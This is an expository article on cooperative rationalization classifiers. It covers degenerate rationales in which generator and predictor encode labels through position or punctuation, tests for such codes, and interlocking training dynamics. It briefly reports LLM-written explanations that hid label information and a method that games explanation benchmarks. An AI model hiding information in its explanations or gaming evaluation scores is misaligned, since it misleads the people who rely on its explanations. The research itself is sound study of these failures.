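# Degenerate rationales in cooperative explanation models and the use of multiple generators

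## What is cooperative rationalization?

Cooperative rationalization is a way of building a text classifier that shows which words it used. One neural network, the generator, selects a small part of the text, called the rationale, and a second, the predictor, assigns a label from that part alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), with fields such as medicine in mind, where people need to check the basis for a prediction before acting on it. Later papers call the design RNP, after that title, and use it as the baseline. Its main weakness is that the two networks can label texts accurately from words that explain nothing, known as a degenerate rationale. One proposed remedy is to train several generators with a single predictor.

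An ordinary neural classifier maps a whole text to a label and gives no reasons. Some methods try to recover the reasons afterwards, for example by changing words and measuring how the output changes. RNP instead makes the explanation part of the computation. Lei and colleagues proposed that a rationale should be short and coherent enough for a person to read, and should be sufficient on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text.

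### One review, step by step

In *MGR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the design with a hotel review: "great hotel with excellent location ! the breakfast buffet is terrific . service is wonderful ." Guests on the site rate several aspects of a hotel separately, and the task is to predict whether this guest rated the location positively or negatively.

The review has 16 tokens, counting punctuation marks. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the word, which gives the input X = [x₁, …, x₁₆]. The generator, typically a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions, computes for every token a probability of selection. Sampling from these probabilities gives the mask M = [m₁, …, m₁₆], a row of zeros and ones. Suppose that M has a 1 at "excellent" and at "location" and a 0 everywhere else. The rationale is then the product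 of mask and input, position by position:

Z = M ⊙ X = [m₁x₁, …, m₁₆x₁₆]

Two word vectors stay unchanged and the other fourteen become zeros. The zeros stay in their places, so Z contains both the chosen words and their positions.

The predictor takes Z and returns a probability for each label. In the illustration it gives 0.1 to "negative" and 0.9 to "positive", and the guest rated the location positively. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which for a single review is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Here it is about 0.11. It would be about 0.69 if the predictor gave each label a probability of 0.5.

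### The training objective

Nobody tells the generator that "excellent location" is the right choice. The training data consist of reviews and labels, and no human rationales enter the training at all. Both networks adjust their parameters, θ_G for the generator and θ_P for the predictor, to lower the same total over the training set:

min over θ_G, θ_P of Σ H(Y, f_P(f_G(X)))

Here f_G(X) is the rationale, f_P(f_G(X)) is the predicted label, Y is the true label and H is cross-entropy. Lei and colleagues used squared error instead, because they predicted star ratings. Most later work turns the ratings into positive and negative labels.

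The objective can also be explained in terms of information theory. The mutual information between label and rationale is I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label before seeing the rationale minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The dataset fixes H(Y), so the most informative rationale is the one with the smallest H(Y|Z). Because H(Y|Z) equals the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor could reach from Z, training the two networks to minimise cross-entropy amounts to searching for the most informative words. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, but caution that the rationales come from one particular generator, and a pattern can be informative in that generator's output without being informative in the original data.

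Left to itself, this objective would favour selecting the whole review, since no part of a text holds more information than all of it. A penalty on the mask prevents that. The form now in common use comes from Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*:

Ω(M) = λ₁·|‖M‖₁/l − s| + λ₂·Σ|mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

‖M‖₁ is the number of selected tokens, l is the text length, s is a target share that the experimenter sets in advance, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The second term counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it penalises scattered selections. With s at 10%, the mask for "excellent location" covers 12.5% of the tokens and misses the target by 0.025. It switches on once and off once, so the sum in the second term is 2. A mask for "excellent" and "wonderful" would select the same number of tokens, but its sum would be 4.

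The original penalty of Lei and colleagues penalized every selected word, so the length of the rationales depended on tuning λ₁. Chang and colleagues changed it to control the length more precisely. The drawback is that the new form also penalizes selections that are too short, even when a review has only a few relevant words. Chang and colleagues report that their model sometimes selected words about the wrong aspect to meet the target length.

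The generator's yes/no choices make it hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradients, which give the direction to nudge each parameter to lower the error, but a tiny change in the generator's parameters usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so there is no direction to follow. Lei and colleagues used a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that draws a few masks from the generator's probabilities, computes the loss for each, and shifts the probabilities towards masks with lower loss. The gradient of the expected loss is the average of loss(M) · ∇log p(M|X), which can be estimated from samples alone, but the estimates are noisy. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) instead used the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the generator's scores and passes them through a smooth function with outputs close to 0 or 1,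 so that ordinary gradients can be computed. Chang and colleagues kept the hard mask and computed gradients as if the rounding had not happened. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) replaces the random yes/no choice for each word with a differentiable alternative. These methods affect how smoothly training runs, but they don't change which rationales the prediction loss rewards.

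### A cooperative game, and what it guarantees

The word "cooperative" comes from game theory. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes the generator and the predictor as two players who share the goal of high predictive accuracy, subject to limits on the rationale's size and form. Both receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss. In a generative adversarial network, by contrast, one network gains when the other fails. The shared payoff does not depend on whether a human reader can make sense of the rationale, or on what is in the complement, the text that the generator leaves out.

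In return, the design guarantees that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction, a property that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls "certification of exclusion". RNP passes unselected words to the predictor as zeros, so if someone changed "terrific" to "awful" in the hotel review and the mask stayed the same, the predicted rating for location could not change. Attention, the more familiar way of showing which words a network weighs, lacks this guarantee. It gives every word a weight between 0 and 1, and a word with a low weight can still affect the prediction.

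The condition about the mask matters because the generator reads the whole review. Changing "terrific" could lead it to select different words, which might change the label. The certificate therefore covers the predictor's input but not why the generator selected it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The two are easily confused, but an explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that reads well but does not describe how the model works. This may be the worst case, since a convincing explanation gives the judge reason to trust it.

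Researchers have settled on a narrow test under which a rationale is faithful if the selected text was provably the predictor's only input. RNP passes this test by construction. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how a model can pass and still explain nothing to its user. The generator predicts the label from the full text and encodes it in the mask, for example by selecting words near the beginning for one label and near the end for the other. The predictor then infers the label from the positions of the selected words and ignores the words themselves.

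To test whether masks carry such signals, they trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. For models of the Lei type, the classifier was right 69% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on AG News, where chance is 25%. On a third dataset, Evidence Inference, it did no better than chance. They note that the masks often contain information about the label, but that the experiment does not prove the predictors use it. Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization gives a starker, though hand-picked, example in which RNP selected only a full stop from a beer review and still predicted the right label. Such a rationale gives a user no basis for disputing the prediction.

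### Datasets and measures

Two review datasets are the standard benchmarks. BeerAdvocate has about 1.5 million beer reviews, averaging 145 words, with separate ratings for appearance, smell (usually called aroma), palate, taste and overall impression. Experiments normally use appearance, aroma and palate, and treat each as a separate task. They follow Bao and colleagues in counting ratings of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as negative and ratings of 0.6 or more as positive.

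Lei and colleagues found that the aspect ratings are correlated, with an average correlation of 63.5% and a maximum of 79.1%, between taste and the overall score. A sentence praising the aroma therefore predicts the appearance rating fairly well, even though it is not a reason for that rating. This is a spurious correlation. To weaken these correlations, they built a "decorrelated" subset for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression to predict the aspect's rating from the other four and kept the reviews with the largest error, such as those of beers that looked good but smelled bad, or the reverse. They left out taste because it still correlated above 50% with the overall score. The original data test a method against both spurious correlations and meaningless patterns, while the decorrelated data mostly test it against meaningless patterns.

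HotelReview comes from TripAdvisor, with location, service and cleanliness as its aspects. Ratings above 3 stars count as positive and ratings below 3 as negative.

Both collections include a small set of reviews in which people marked the relevant text. For beer, annotators labelled each sentence with the aspect or aspects it covers, so the "human rationale" for palate is every sentence about palate, whether or not it expresses an opinion. For hotels, Bao and colleagues collected rationales for 200 reviews per aspect. Liu and colleagues (2023) list these sizes, with positive reviews before the slash and negative ones after it:

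| Aspect | Training reviews, original | Training reviews, decorrelated | Annotated reviews | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 202,385 / 12,897 | 16,891 / 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer: aroma | 172,299 / 30,564 | 15,169 / 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer: palate | 176,038 / 27,639 | 13,652 / 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel: location | 7,236 / 7,236 | – | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
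| Hotel: service | 50,742 / 50,742 | – | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 75,049 / 75,049 | – | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

The annotated beer reviews are almost all positive. For appearance, only 13 of 936 are negative. A model that chose sensible words in positive reviews and punctuation in negative ones would score only slightly lower than one that chose sensible words in both, even though researchers use this benchmark to detect that kind of failure. The hotel annotations are balanced and do not have this problem.

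Papers report five numbers. Sparsity (S) is the average percentage of tokens that the generator selects. Accuracy (Acc) is the predictor's accuracy on the label. Precision (P) is the share of selected tokens that annotators marked, and recall (R) is the share of marked tokens that the generator selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). These scores can only be interpreted together with S. If annotators marked 18.5% of the text and the generator can select only 10%, even a perfect selection has a recall of roughly 54% and an F1 of about 70%.

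Lei and colleagues reported only precision, which was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, with 7% to 14% of the words selected. When Chang and colleagues ran RNP on positive and negative labels, with 10% to 12% of the words selected, precision was 72.0%, 70.5% and 53.1%. They warn against comparing the results directly because the task had changed and become harder. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that it may be harder because a yes/no label gives the generator less feedback than a numerical rating does, which makes the two networks more likely to settle on a private code.

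P, R and F1 compare a rationale with human judgement, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. This is less of a problem for RNP, because the narrow kind of faithfulness is the same for every model of this type, and because the method is meant to find what in a text accounts for its label, which human annotators can reasonably judge. The annotations do sometimes affect the results through model selection. Chang and colleagues tried five values for each setting and reported the best test score near the target sparsity, so the human rationales affected which trained model they reported, though not the training itself.

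## How can a rationale predict the label and explain nothing?

The positional code that Jacovi and Goldberg describe can use just one word, with the generator selecting the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this example to define degeneration, in which the rationale encodes the label through trivial information, such as punctuation or position, instead of containing the words that account for it. In another example from the same paper, the generator highlights a full stop in positive texts and a comma in negative ones. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that selects the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one.

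By the standard that RNP trains for, these codes are as good as a real explanation. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes three conditions that a rationale should meet, and the codes fail only one of them. With Z for the rationale, Zᶜ for the complement and M for the mask, the conditions are:

- Sufficiency: p(Y|Z) = p(Y|X). The rationale predicts the label as well as the whole text does.
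- Compactness: Σ Mₜ ≤ s and Σ|Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁| ≤ c. The rationale has at most s words, and the mask switches on and off at most c times.
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y|Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y|Z) + h. Someone who sees only the unselected words is more uncertain about the label, by at least a margin h, than someone who sees only the rationale.

If the full text always determines the label, then in the code of first and last words, the position of the selected word determines it too. H(Y|Z) is therefore zero, and the rationale is sufficient. At one word, it is also as compact as a rationale can be. But the rest of the review still contains all the evidence, so H(Y|Zᶜ) is also close to zero, and the code fails the comprehensiveness condition for any reasonable margin. RNP enforces sufficiency through its prediction loss and compactness through its penalty on the mask, but it has no term for comprehensiveness. Any generator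 with enough capacity to guess the label from the full text could therefore settle on such a code.

### Degeneration and spurious correlation

A rationale can also fail because it describes the wrong aspect, as a beer review in *MGR* shows. The reviewer rated the aroma positively and wrote that "the smell was ever so hoppy", but also called the appearance nice and the mouthfeel crisp. RNP predicted the aroma rating correctly, but from text about another aspect. It relied on a spurious correlation between aspects that exists in the data before any generator selects text, and an ordinary classifier trained on full reviews could learn it too.

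In the other review, the reviewer rated the appearance negatively and described the beer as "light yellow to almost clear". RNP again predicted the right label, this time based on whether the rationale contained the word "appearance". That word is only the passage's heading, and reviewers use it whether or not they like what they see. Liu and colleagues (2023) trace this outcome to early training. An untrained generator may happen to select such words in negative reviews, the predictor overfits to them, and its feedback then leads the generator to keep selecting them. This mutual reinforcement is called interlocking.

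The two failures need different remedies. Decorrelating the data makes the first less rewarding but does not address the second, because the heading was never correlated with the rating.

### A third network for the unselected words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* turns the comprehensiveness condition into a third player, the complement predictor. This is a classifier that receives only the unselected words and learns to predict the label from them. The generator's loss then includes an extra term:

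L_g = max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

L_p is the cross-entropy of the ordinary predictor and L_c that of the complement predictor. Suppose h is 0.5 and L_p is 0.11. If the unselected words predict the label almost as well as the rationale does, with L_c at 0.16, the generator's penalty is 0.45. If the complement predictor does no better than chance between two labels, with L_c at about 0.69, the penalty is zero. The generator therefore cooperates with the ordinary predictor and competes with the complement predictor. The paper proves that a selection meeting all three conditions is a global optimum of the generator's full loss. The proof does not show that training will find such a selection, or that one exists for every text, since a review may contain more evidence than the length limit allows the generator to select.

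The same paper also introduced the introspective generator. A classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the generator receives this prediction as an extra input. This was meant to improve accuracy by giving the generator a particular label to find evidence for. But as the paper points out, the generator can simply encode the label in the rationale instead. Degeneration should therefore be most visible in the introspective generator without the third player, which makes it a useful test case.

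The main experiment used 12,000 training passages and 1,695 test passages about a beer's appearance, cut from longer reviews using headings such as "appearance:". The generator could select eight words on average, in four pieces. A second task was to classify the relation between two marked items in a sentence, such as cause and effect, into one of 19 classes. For the models without a third player, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the unselected words only for measurement. The table gives accuracy in percent.

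| Selection method | Beer: rationale | Beer: unselected words | Relations: rationale | Relations: unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text selected | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| RNP | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| RNP with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective generator | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Introspective generator with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

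On the beer passages, the words selected by the introspective generator give 87.0% accuracy, matching the full text, but the words it leaves out still give 85.8%. Removing eight words at random lowers the accuracy of the remaining text more, so the eight words the generator selected evidently held little of the evidence. Part of the 85.8% may come from the selection encoding the label, because the complement has gaps where the selected words were, and a classifier could learn to predict the label from the position of the gaps. Adding the complement predictor to training lowers the complement's accuracy to 73.6% and the rationale's accuracy by 1.7 points.

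Most of that improvement undoes damage that introspection had caused. With plain RNP, accuracy from the unselected words was already down to 74.6%, and adding the complement predictor lowered it by only 1.4 points. All these figures are far above the 51.3% that a classifier gets from an empty text. The effect on plain RNP was larger in the relation task, where complement accuracy fell from 36.8% to 30.9%. On a third task, retrieving similar questions from the AskUbuntu forum, the complement predictor raised RNP's retrieval score from 43.64 to 48.58 but lowered the score from the unselected words only from 47.84 to 46.13. The paper's explanation is that the questions contain too many informative words for the generator to capture them all, and that the best models came from early in training.

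On full beer reviews with human annotations, choosing between RNP and the introspective generator by accuracy would have meant picking the one with worse explanations. With 10% of the words selected, the introspective generator was more accurate than RNP (87.10% versus 82.05%), but its rationales were less precise (68.37% versus 86.14%). Adding the complement predictor raised precision to 85.67% and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 86.16%.

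The researchers also tested whether people could judge sentiment from the unselected words. Two evaluators who were not authors saw beer passages with the rationale replaced by asterisks. They guessed the sentiment, then said whether the remaining text was sufficient to judge by. They had to guess first because people who may answer "unknown" straight away tend to do so to save time. With rationales from plain RNP removed, the evaluators found the text insufficient in 43.5% of cases and guessed 63.5% of the labels correctly. With rationales from the full three-player model removed, they found it insufficient in 54.0% of cases and guessed 58.0% correctly. The difference in how often they found the text insufficient was statistically significant. On a subset of 50 examples, the two evaluators agreed 76% of the time on whether the text was sufficient.

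The test supports the claim that the full model leaves less visible evidence behind. It does not include the introspective generator without the third player, so it does not directly show how people would see the worst case. People guessed 58.0% of the labels correctly from text on which a trained classifier reached 73.6%. The classifier had learned from thousands of examples and could use weak statistical links, or gaps in the text, that mean nothing to a human reader.

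The penalty meant to prevent degeneration can make spurious correlation worse, because it applies to anything in the complement that predicts the label, relevant or not. In a review of several aspects, praise for the taste helps to predict the aroma rating, so the generator can lower its loss by selecting that praise as well. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports something similar in the relation task. For a sentence about working at a software company to pay off college loans, the two marked items, "software" and "company", were enough to identify the relation, but the three-player model also selected "working" and "loans". The paper suggests that such words correlate with the labels in the dataset.

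### How selection creates a correlation

A comma or a heading is independent of the label in the data, so it may seem odd that a predictor can learn anything from it. Liu and colleagues (2025) trace this to a step that earlier work had overlooked. They call a pattern T trivial if P(Y|T) = P(Y), meaning that its presence in a text does not change the odds of either label. The predictor, however, never sees a random sample of patterns and labels. It sees what one particular generator g has selected, and so learns P(Y|Z,g), not P(Y|Z). Independence in the original data does not carry over:

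Y ⊥ Z does not imply Y ⊥ Z | g

Suppose that 100 reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, all contain both a comma and a full stop. Knowing that a review contains a full stop leaves the probability of a positive label at 0.5. Now suppose a generator selects one of these marks from each review, and happens to select the full stop in 30 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. Of the 50 reviews with a selected full stop, 30 are positive, so the probability of a positive label is 0.6 when the full stop is selected. A predictor that learns this pattern lowers its average cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.673.

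The gain is tiny, but training can enlarge it. Once the predictor associates full stops with positive labels, the generator lowers the shared loss by selecting them more often in positive reviews. If it selects them in 45 positive reviews and 5 negative ones, a selected full stop indicates a positive review with probability 0.9, and the cross-entropy drops to 0.325. The reviews have not changed, so a reader without the generator's selections still cannot use full stops to predict the label.

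This correlation can grow only because the generator reads the whole review. Its choice of punctuation mark depends on the text, and the text depends on the label, so the mark comes to encode what the generator has inferred from the review. If the generator chose the mark at random for each review, full stops would appear about equally often in both classes, and the predictor would have nothing to learn that generalizes to new reviews.

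Liu and colleagues trained a generator on the sparsity and coherence penalties alone, so that it selected 10% of each aroma review without any signal about the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a classifier trained on full texts. When they gave the same fragments to the full-text classifier, it got only about 58% right. They conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment and that the predictor had learned to predict the label from meaningless patterns.

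The experiment is better evidence of overfitting by the predictor than of a code shared by two networks. This generator could not have learned a code, because its training did not involve the label. If its selections had happened to carry the label reliably, the predictor should also have done well on new reviews, since the generator would have applied the same rule to them. But accuracy on the validation set was poor. The predictor more likely memorised its training examples, since a dozen or so words may be enough to recognise one review among 30,000.

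The 58% probably also understates what the fragments contain, because the judge was trained on complete reviews and then had to classify texts missing 90% of their words. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.70% accuracy on beer appearance. The dataset is different, but the result suggests that random fragments hold more information than a judge trained on full text can extract. The experiment does establish a precondition for degeneration, which is that a predictor can fit nearly any selection during training. Its high accuracy is therefore no reliable sign that the generator has chosen well. The introspective generator's 85.8% is better evidence for codes, as is Jacovi and Goldberg's finding that masks alone often reveal a model's decision.

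### How to detect a code

Researchers can measure complement accuracy for any trained model, without human annotation, by fitting a new classifier to the unselected words. A high value shows that evidence remains outside the rationale, but this can happen for several reasons. The generator may be using a code, or it may have selected text about the wrong aspect. The text may also repeat itself. If a guest calls the room spotless and later praises the clean bathroom, the generator can select either phrase to explain the cleanliness rating and leave the other in the complement.

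A more direct test for a code is to give the rationale to a classifier that was trained on full texts, without the generator. This classifier has not learned that full stops mean "positive", so its accuracy should collapse on a coded rationale. It would still predict the aroma label from praise for the taste, however, because it learned the same spurious correlation from the data. The test can therefore separate these two failures, which complement accuracy does not distinguish. Its weakness is that rationales are short fragments, very different from the texts the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier on rationales removes this mismatch but creates a worse problem, because the classifier can then learn the code too.

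Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise called EVAL-X in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They train the judge on inputs from which each feature has been removed or kept by coin toss. The judge learns to handle incomplete inputs, but the gaps carry no information about the label. They tested EVAL-X on L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor jointly, as RNP does. L2X classified images of handwritten digits from a single pixel with 96.0% accuracy. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits. L2X's selector had identified the digit from the full image and encoded it in the position of the pixel.

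Jethani and colleagues also prove that the joint objective rewards signaling the label through which feature is selected. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes every selected feature, the best joint solution never selects more than one feature. A 784-pixel image has far more positions than are needed to signal ten digits, and a 145-word review has far more than are needed to signal two labels.

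EVAL-X can predict accurately from some sparse selections, although it had hardly ever seen an image reduced to a single pixel, since its coin tosses keep about half the pixels. REAL-X, introduced alongside EVAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections so that the predictor cannot adapt to the selector. It reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X came last with 3.57, so the radiologists' rankings agreed with EVAL-X in this case.

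In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that the test has gaps by constructing two simple codes that get the best possible score from EVAL-X. They also examined a popular score that shares the name comprehensiveness with the condition above but measures how far a model's own confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. They added a component that recognises texts with words removed and lowers the model's confidence on them. For film reviews, this raised one method's score from 0.18 to 0.89 and the score for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, although the model's predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. A model's behaviour on fragments is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour on whole texts, particularly if its developers have optimised for the score.

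In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding, which these tests are meant to detect. An explanation encodes if the label depends on which inputs were selected, even given the values of those inputs. In the example with 100 reviews, the probability of the label is 0.5 given that a review contains a full stop, but 0.9 given that the generator selected the full stop, and the increase is due to encoding. They prove that EVAL-X and two tests based on retraining do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above explanations with it, and they propose a new score, STRIPE-X, that does. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in explanations that a large language model had written for film reviews, even though the prompt asked for explanations without it.

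A much simpler check is possible when the likely code is known. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, used single-sentence rationales and saw degeneration in most of their training runs. Usually, the generator ended up using position as the code, selecting the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. They record the selected sentence's position in each review, divide the positions into ten equal bins, and compare the two classes. If the classes differ by more than 20% in any bin, they discard that checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training. They apply the same rule to the first two sentences separately. For example, a model that chose the first sentence in 60% of positive reviews and 15% of negative ones would fail.

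The filter is easy to run and needs no annotations, but it would miss a code made of commas and full stops spread evenly through the text. It could also reject a sound model if unhappy customers really do put their complaint first. It only chooses among saved models and doesn't change the training objective.

Plyler and Chi also tested the complement predictor independently. Compared with their basic rationalization model, it improved precision on beer appearance (from 47.5% to 56.4%) and palate (from 23.1% to 30.9%), but lowered it on beer smell and all three hotel aspects, including hotel location (from 71.0% to 60.3%). Results varied considerably between the three runs of each method, and the filter had presumably already removed the cases that the complement predictor was designed to fix. The aspects in these data were also still correlated, and when aspects are correlated, the penalty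 can push a generator towards irrelevant text.

### Codes that look like explanations

The codes so far are easy to spot because a comma is clearly not a reason for a label. Zheng and colleagues show that a code can be much less obvious. In their example, a classifier first predicts a label from the whole text. A selector then picks the three most positive words in the text if the label is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative, and a final classifier recovers the label from those words. Words such as "great", "charming" and "fun" look like a good rationale, but the selector chose them to match a label that the first classifier had already predicted by a process nobody can inspect. One could then train a single generator to imitate the first two steps, and the result would look like any other RNP model.

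An evaluator such as EVAL-X would presumably give this rationale a high score, and human annotators would often approve of it too, since the three words suggest the right label. Rationale F1 cannot show whether the generator selected the words because they were the evidence or because they matched a label it had already inferred from something else.

F1 also has a more mundane weakness on the beer reviews. Annotators marked whole sentences, so every token in the right sentence counts as correct, including punctuation. A generator that selected a comma from the appearance sentence of negative reviews and a full stop from that of positive ones would have a precision of 100%. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a real case close to this. When RNP was trained on passages about appearance with a strict length limit, the generator mostly selected colour words such as "dark-brown"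 and "yellow". The paper's interpretation is that the generator had divided the colours into a positive and a negative group and was using them as signals. Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for the full text, which suggests that the signals did not generalise well. Some colours may actually be associated with higher ratings, so the case is less clear than a punctuation code would be. But nearly all of these words would count as correct under sentence-level annotation.

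Zheng and colleagues argue that the complement predictor cannot rule out disguised codes either. A generator could select all the relevant words, leaving nothing useful in the complement, and also select the first one or two words of the text to signal the label. The predictor would use only the signal, and the relevant words would make the rationale look more convincing. This example may not work as described, because in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* the complement keeps a blank wherever the generator selected a word. The complement predictor could therefore infer the label from whether the second word was missing. A signal that depends on the identity of a word would be harder for it to detect. If the generator selects either a comma or a full stop, the blank shows where the mark was but not necessarily which one it was.

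They think the underlying problem is that nobody understands how the generator selects a rationale. To test how predictable the selection is, they trained two rationale models on short film reviews and replaced single words with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". For 91 of 100 such changes, people judged that the sentiment was the same and that the same rationale still supported it. When the model's prediction also stayed the same, the rationale changed in 22.6% of cases for a model trained with policy gradients, as in Lei and colleagues' original design, and in 33.5% for the differentiable alternative. In the differentiable model, over 70% of the rationale changes affected words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away.

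A generator choosing between two equally good phrases may switch for no important reason, so instability doesn't prove there is a code. But it does make a code hard to notice, because small, unexplained changes in the selection are normal. Zheng and colleagues also showed graduate students with machine learning experience ten examples of a model's selections, then asked them to match rationales to the original and altered versions of 20 other sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as guessing would give.

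## Why does a single generator get stuck on a bad rationale?

A code can have as low a loss as a sound rationale, so nothing in RNP's training steers the networks away from it. But some RNP models end up with rationales that are poor even by the training loss, and they classify less accurately than the same two networks could. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* attributes this to interlocking, in which each network keeps the other from reaching a better solution. If both networks have enough capacity, the generator at the global minimum of the loss selects the most informative text that the length limit allows, but interlocking may prevent gradient training from reaching that minimum.

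### How the two networks hold each other in place

Suppose each beer review has two sentences and the generator must select one. The label is the aroma rating. X₁ describes the aroma, and X₂ describes the appearance, which predicts the aroma rating less well. Suppose also that an unlucky start leads the generator to select X₂ in nearly every review.

The predictor then trains on sentences about appearance and learns to classify them. It trains on almost no sentences about aroma, so when the generator selects X₁, the prediction is poor and the loss is high. The loss is the generator's only information about the quality of its choice, so its next update makes X₁ less likely. The predictor now sees even fewer sentences about aroma. X₁ is the better evidence, but it would produce a lower loss only with a predictor that had trained on it.

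The paper presents this as a game with made-up payoffs. Both players receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss.

| | Predictor fits X₁ | Predictor fits X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects X₁ | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects X₂ | −20 | −2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The top left cell is an equilibrium because the payoff falls from −1 to −20 if only the generator switches to X₂, and to −10 if only the predictor switches. The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium because the payoff falls from −2 to −10 if only the generator switches, and to −20 if only the predictor does. Both players would be better off at −1, but they would have to switch together, and gradient descent only moves each network in the direction that helps if the other stays fixed. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Decoupled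 Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, the difficulty in this kind of game is which equilibrium the players reach, not whether they converge.

### Why the loss has a hill in the middle

The paper traces the two equilibria to the shape of the loss. Let πᵢ(X) be the probability that the generator selects sentence i of review X, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the cross-entropy of a predictor with parameters θ when it reads that sentence. The expected loss is

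L(π, θ) = E[Σᵢ πᵢ(X) · ℓᵢ(θ)]

and the loss with the best possible predictor for a given generator is

L\*(π) = min over θ of L(π, θ)

The theorem is that L\* is concave in π. This means that if one blends two selection policies π and π′ in proportions β and 1 − β, the loss of the blend is at least the weighted average of their separate losses:

L\*(βπ + (1−β)π′) ≥ β·L\*(π) + (1−β)·L\*(π′)

The proof takes three steps:

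- Hold the predictor fixed. Each selection probability then appears once in the sum, multiplied by a number that does not depend on π. The loss is therefore linear in the probabilities, and the loss of a blend equals the weighted average of the two losses.
- Let θ̂ be the best predictor for the blend. By the first step, L\*(βπ + (1−β)π′) = β·L(π, θ̂) + (1−β)·L(π′, θ̂).
- θ̂ cannot do better on π than the best predictor for π does, so L(π, θ̂) ≥ L\*(π). The same holds for π′. Putting both into the second step gives the inequality.

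In other words, a single predictor that has to serve two policies does no better on average than two specialists would.

In the payoff table, let p be the probability that the generator selects X₁, and suppose the predictor can only fit X₁ or fit X₂. Its expected loss is 1·p + 20·(1−p) = 20 − 19p if it fits X₁, and 10·p + 2·(1−p) = 2 + 8p if it fits X₂. The best predictor uses whichever strategy has the lower expected loss.

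| Probability of selecting X₁ | Predictor fits X₁ | Predictor fits X₂ | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 15.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 10.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 9/10 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The loss is 2 when the generator always selects the worse sentence, rises to about 7.3 when it selects the better one two thirds of the time, and falls to 1 when it always selects the better one. Below that two-thirds point, selecting the better sentence slightly more often raises the loss. With these numbers, even a generator that starts by selecting each sentence half the time ends up selecting the worse one.

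The position of the peak depends on the losses for mismatched pairs as well as on how good the sentences are. If the 20 in the table were a 10, the peak would be at 8/17, or 47%, and the coin-tossing generator would end up at X₁. The starting point can therefore determine the outcome, so one might train several generators and hope that most start on the right side of the peak.

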